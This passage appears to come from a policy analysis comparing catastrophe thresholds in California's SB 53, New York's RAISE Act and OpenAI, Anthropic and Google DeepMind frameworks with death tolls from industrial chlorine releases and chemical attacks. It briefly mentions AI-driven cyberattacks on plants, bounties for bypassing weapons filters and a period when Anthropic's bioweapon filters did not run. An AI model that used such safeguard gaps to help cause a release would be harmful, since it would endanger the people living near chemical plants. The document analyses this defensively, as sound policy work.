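These results are a good reason to think that cyberattacks on industry will become more likely to succeed unless defences also improve. Defences may improve, since AISI notes that defenders are using the same models to find flaws in their own systems. No published test lets us estimate the probability of a toxic release from either trend, and a model's success rate on a range is not that probability. AISI plans to add active defenders to future ranges, which should make the results a better guide to how often real intrusions would succeed.

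## Which severity threshold AI rules use, and which events pass it

AI rules differ by a factor of at least 40 in how many victims they require for a catastrophe. The California and New York laws set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while OpenAI's main safety policy sets it at thousands. Graniteville comes close to the laws' threshold, and Bhopal is the only industrial gas release that clearly passes OpenAI's.

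### The numbers

California's SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property (wording reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the harm must arise from a single incident, so a series of attacks that killed ten people each would not qualify, even if the total exceeded 50. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, crimes a model commits on its own, and loss of control.

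The threshold determines which risks a large developer must cover in the safety framework it is required to publish, but passing the threshold does not ban a model.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). The amended definition, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says "more than fifty people". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the Act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

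An earlier draft of SB 53 also used 100, so both states halved the threshold before their laws took effect. Some of the events below fall between 50 and 100.

One of OpenAI's two thresholds appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The framework covers risks that include "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in losses from one incident. This wording leaves out serious injuries, which California's law counts. Because of the word "include", the framework may still cover injuries, but a reader who took the wording as a summary of the law would think the law narrower than it is.

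OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In a footnote, OpenAI says it deliberately set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

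### Policies that use words instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no number of deaths. Separate compliance documents cover statutory definitions such as California's. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy's benchmark is an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

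No chemical event in history comes near that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from the pandemic. The low end is 1,000 times the 7,000 deaths at the top of the most likely range for Bhopal's first days. The threshold for known weapons is vaguer, covering chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". If "catastrophic" has the meaning given above, it is hard to think of a known chemical weapon that would qualify. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend such a strict reading, since it explicitly lists chemical weapons, but the policy sets no minimum number of deaths.

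The September 2025 update to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes severity in words, referring to the harm from AI manipulation as "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no death toll for chemical risks either, but its chemical category is wide. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as the company's public summary under the Code, follows the Code's wording and covers "attacks or accidents" and the release of "weapons or materials". On its face, that wording could include a release from a factory, whereas the American laws refer only to weapons.

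### What a capability threshold measures

A severity threshold applies to an event, while a capability threshold applies to what a model can help someone do. A model meets OpenAI's "High" capability threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can meet that threshold without anyone being hurt, and a chemical accident that kills thousands doesn't affect whether a model meets it.

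Severity is one of five tests that OpenAI applies before it tracks a danger this closely. The others require a plausible route from the AI capability to the harm, a way to measure the capability, harm that is immediate or can't be remedied, and an outcome that is "net new", meaning that it was not already possible with existing tools at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. A toxic release on the scale of Bhopal has happened before, in 1984, but another might still be net new if AI enabled people to cause it who could not have done so before.

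OpenAI and Anthropic both concentrate on biology in their testing. OpenAI says it puts biological tests first because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Under chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's February report similarly lists a trial of the model's help in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, expert testing on bioweapons, two sets of virology tasks and a set of biology laboratory skills. A finding that a model has reached a "chemical and biological" threshold may therefore be weak evidence of what it can do in chemistry.

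In its June 2026 proposals for regulation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. But it asked governments to prioritize biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, a list that omits chemical weapons.

It is unclear how these rules would treat sabotage of a chemical plant. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that SB 53 covers help with the "creation or release" of a chemical weapon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people, but SB 53 doesn't define the term, and a court might read it more narrowly. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but that provision might not cover a person who used a model as one tool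 among several. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with sabotage under cybersecurity, where it lists hacking "military or industrial systems" among the possible results of its highest capability level.

### The events against the thresholds

The table compares the main events and estimates with four thresholds. The first two count only deaths, the third is the current legal test in California and New York, and the fourth is OpenAI's. Here, "thousands" means 2,000 or more.

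| Event or estimate | Deaths | Over 50 deaths | 100 deaths or more | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industrial accidents** | | | | | |
| West Virginia, 2016 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Graniteville, 2005 | 9 | No | No | Depends on definition | No |
| Aqaba, 2022 | 13 | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Huai'an, 2005 | 29 | No | No | Probably | No |
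| Zărnești, 1939 | About 60 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 2,500–7,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Chemical attacks** | | | | | |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 13–14 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Douma, 2018 | 43 | No | No | Probably | No |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | 83–100 | Yes | Borderline | Yes | No |
| Ypres, 22 April 1915 | 800–1,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 900–1,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
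| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200–5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Estimates** | | | | | |
| Full chlorine rail car, at the rates of past accidents | 16–80 | Depends on rate | No | Probably | No |
| Blister agent planning scenario | 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Petroleum planning scenario | 350 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| National Academies committee | Over 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Sarin planning scenario | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
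| Worst US facility, Homeland Security, 2005 | Under 10,000 | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Chlorine planning scenario | 17,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine rail car in Washington | 17,000–100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Army's figure of 2.4 million is missing because it counts people who might seek treatment, and nobody knows how many of them would be badly hurt.

On deaths alone, only two of the six accidents pass 50, and only Bhopal passes 100. Four of the six attacks pass 50. These proportions are not rates, because the table leaves out hundreds of small accidents and many small attacks. They do show that an ordinary chlorine accident, even a notorious one, usually kills fewer than 50 people, while nearly all the official estimates are far above 50. The choice between 50 and 100 therefore matters quite a lot for real events, though an analyst who worked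 only from the estimates would conclude that it hardly matters.

### When the injured decide the answer

In the clearest case, the Tokyo subway attack, the 12 deaths in early counts and the 54 severe injuries total 66 people. That meets the threshold in current laws, but not the threshold of 100 used in some drafts, unless some of the 980 moderate injuries also count as serious. Under the 50-death test in OpenAI's governance framework, the attack would not count as a catastrophe.

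Graniteville is even closer to the threshold. SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined but doesn't define "serious injury", so the result depends on which patients count. Eight people died before reaching a hospital, and hospitals admitted 71 others. If every admission counts as a serious injury, the total is 79 and the accident passes. If only the 41 patients with badly injured lungs count, the total is 49 or 50, depending on whether the one patient who died in hospital was among them, and the accident misses by one or two people. If only intensive care patients count, the total is about 33.

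Whether the Ghouta attack passes OpenAI's higher threshold also depends on injuries. The attack killed 900 to 1,400 people, so reaching 2,000 would require another 600 to 1,100 gravely injured. That is quite possible, since 3,600 to 5,900 people were hurt or treated, but nobody has published a reliable count by severity. The blister agent scenario would pass almost entirely on injuries, with 150 deaths and 70,000 people in hospital.

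### When money decides the answer

Counting financial loss rarely changes whether a toxic gas release passes the threshold, because gas harms people and leaves most buildings standing. Union Carbide's $470 million settlement for Bhopal was less than half of California's $1 billion threshold, before adjusting for inflation, and it compensated people for deaths and injuries, which the law doesn't count as property damage. The costliest confirmed attack in the terrorism catalogue, in Peru in 1983, did $30 million of damage. A fire or explosion at a large plant could do more than $1 billion of damage without killing anybody, but that is a different kind of accident from a gas release.

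The two kinds of rule also count different losses. California counts property damage or loss, while OpenAI counts "economic damage", a wider term that could include closed businesses and the cost of evacuation. In the petroleum planning scenario, up to 700,000 people evacuate. If each evacuee cost $200 per day, a figure made up for illustration, a week's evacuation would cost $980 million, very little of it property damage. The evacuation would have to last nearly four years to cost $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". A chemical release would almost certainly have to reach OpenAI's threshold through deaths and injuries.

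### Does equal severity justify equal concern?

One argument for treating the two kinds of event alike is that they can kill the same number of people. If 5,000 deaths from a nerve agent would justify strict safeguards on AI models, then 5,000 deaths from a damaged chlorine tank should too. The laws seem to support this, since each applies a single threshold to all the incidents it covers. The Bhopal release and the Halabja attack both pass every threshold in the table, so industrial releases can't be dismissed as a lesser class of harm.

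The argument is right about severity, but to decide what to do, AI developers also need to know how likely an event is and how much their models change that likelihood. In an invented example, two kinds of event would each kill 5,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. AI raises the first chance to 0.2% and the second to 0.11%, which adds an average of five deaths a year through the first and half a death through the second. A developer therefore has ten times as much reason to work on the first, though the two are equally severe. A chemical plant regulator would weigh the two events differently, because it is responsible for the whole risk and not just the part that AI adds.

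#### Likelihood

The risk from biological weapons depends on both their likelihood and their scale. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes and summarises the reasoning in Anthropic's August 2026 report about novel weapons worse than COVID-19. Anthropic estimated that each well-resourced group had a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt had a 1–10% chance of success, and each success had a 5–20% chance per decade of leading to use. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single group. About ten such groups would produce the overall range that Zvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

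Zvi thinks several of these estimates are too low. Even the lowest estimate implies an average of 500 deaths per decade from an event that kills ten million people. An industrial release that killed 5,000 people would have to happen once a century to match that, and 40 times a decade to match the highest estimate. This is a strong reason to put biology first, and Zvi agrees with Anthropic's emphasis, calling a chemical attack "terrible but a much smaller threat". These estimates don't show how industrial releases compare with chemical weapons, because there seems to be no published estimate of this kind for either.

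#### How much AI adds

Anthropic's February report focuses on chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that knowledge can speed up their development, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials. By the same reasoning, chemistry advice from a model should matter less for an industrial release than for a chemical weapon. Industry has already made the gas, and the experts GAO consulted in 1999 thought using a chemical like chlorine took no sophisticated knowledge.

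This is the best argument against extending chemical weapons safeguards to industrial releases, but it applies only to chemistry. If AI adds to the risk of a release, it is more likely to do so through attacks on a plant's computer systems, and filters trained to catch questions about nerve agents would do little to stop those. Developers worried about chemical plants should look first at their models' cybersecurity safeguards.

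#### Existing safeguards

Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include filters that block dangerous answers in real time, checks on exempt users, and rewards for people who report ways to bypass the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to Zvi, about 50,000 people were involved, and Anthropic still rated the risk as low.

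Smaller stocks, better equipment and emergency plans at a chemical plant reduce deaths whether a release starts with a worn valve, a saboteur or a computer program, while a filter on an AI model can only stop harm that involves that model. Since accidents have caused almost all the known deaths from industrial releases, a dollar spent at a dangerous plant probably saves more lives than one spent on stopping a chatbot from discussing that plant. This supports stronger rules for plants, but an AI developer is still responsible if its model makes attacks easier.

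#### Warning time

Anthropic believes chemical attacks would probably need to be repeated many times to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect the attackers before then. Aum Shinrikyo fits this view, since its attacks were small and spread over several years, although the police did not stop the group before its attack in Tokyo. Ghouta and Halabja fit less well, since each attack killed around a thousand people or more. Whether the view holds also depends on what "catastrophic" means. Reaching Anthropic's COVID-19 yardstick would take an impossible number of chemical attacks, but one attack could easily pass California's threshold of 50 casualties.

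The argument doesn't carry over to a large industrial release, because a single failure can release a whole tank. Before Bhopal, the authorities had no series of smaller disasters to learn from, though the plant's three earlier leaks were a warning to its managers. But officials know where large stocks are and can prepare the people nearby, which they can't do for a weapon hidden in an unknown place. That preparation has to be finished before a release begins, since at Graniteville most of the victims died long before the first official warning.
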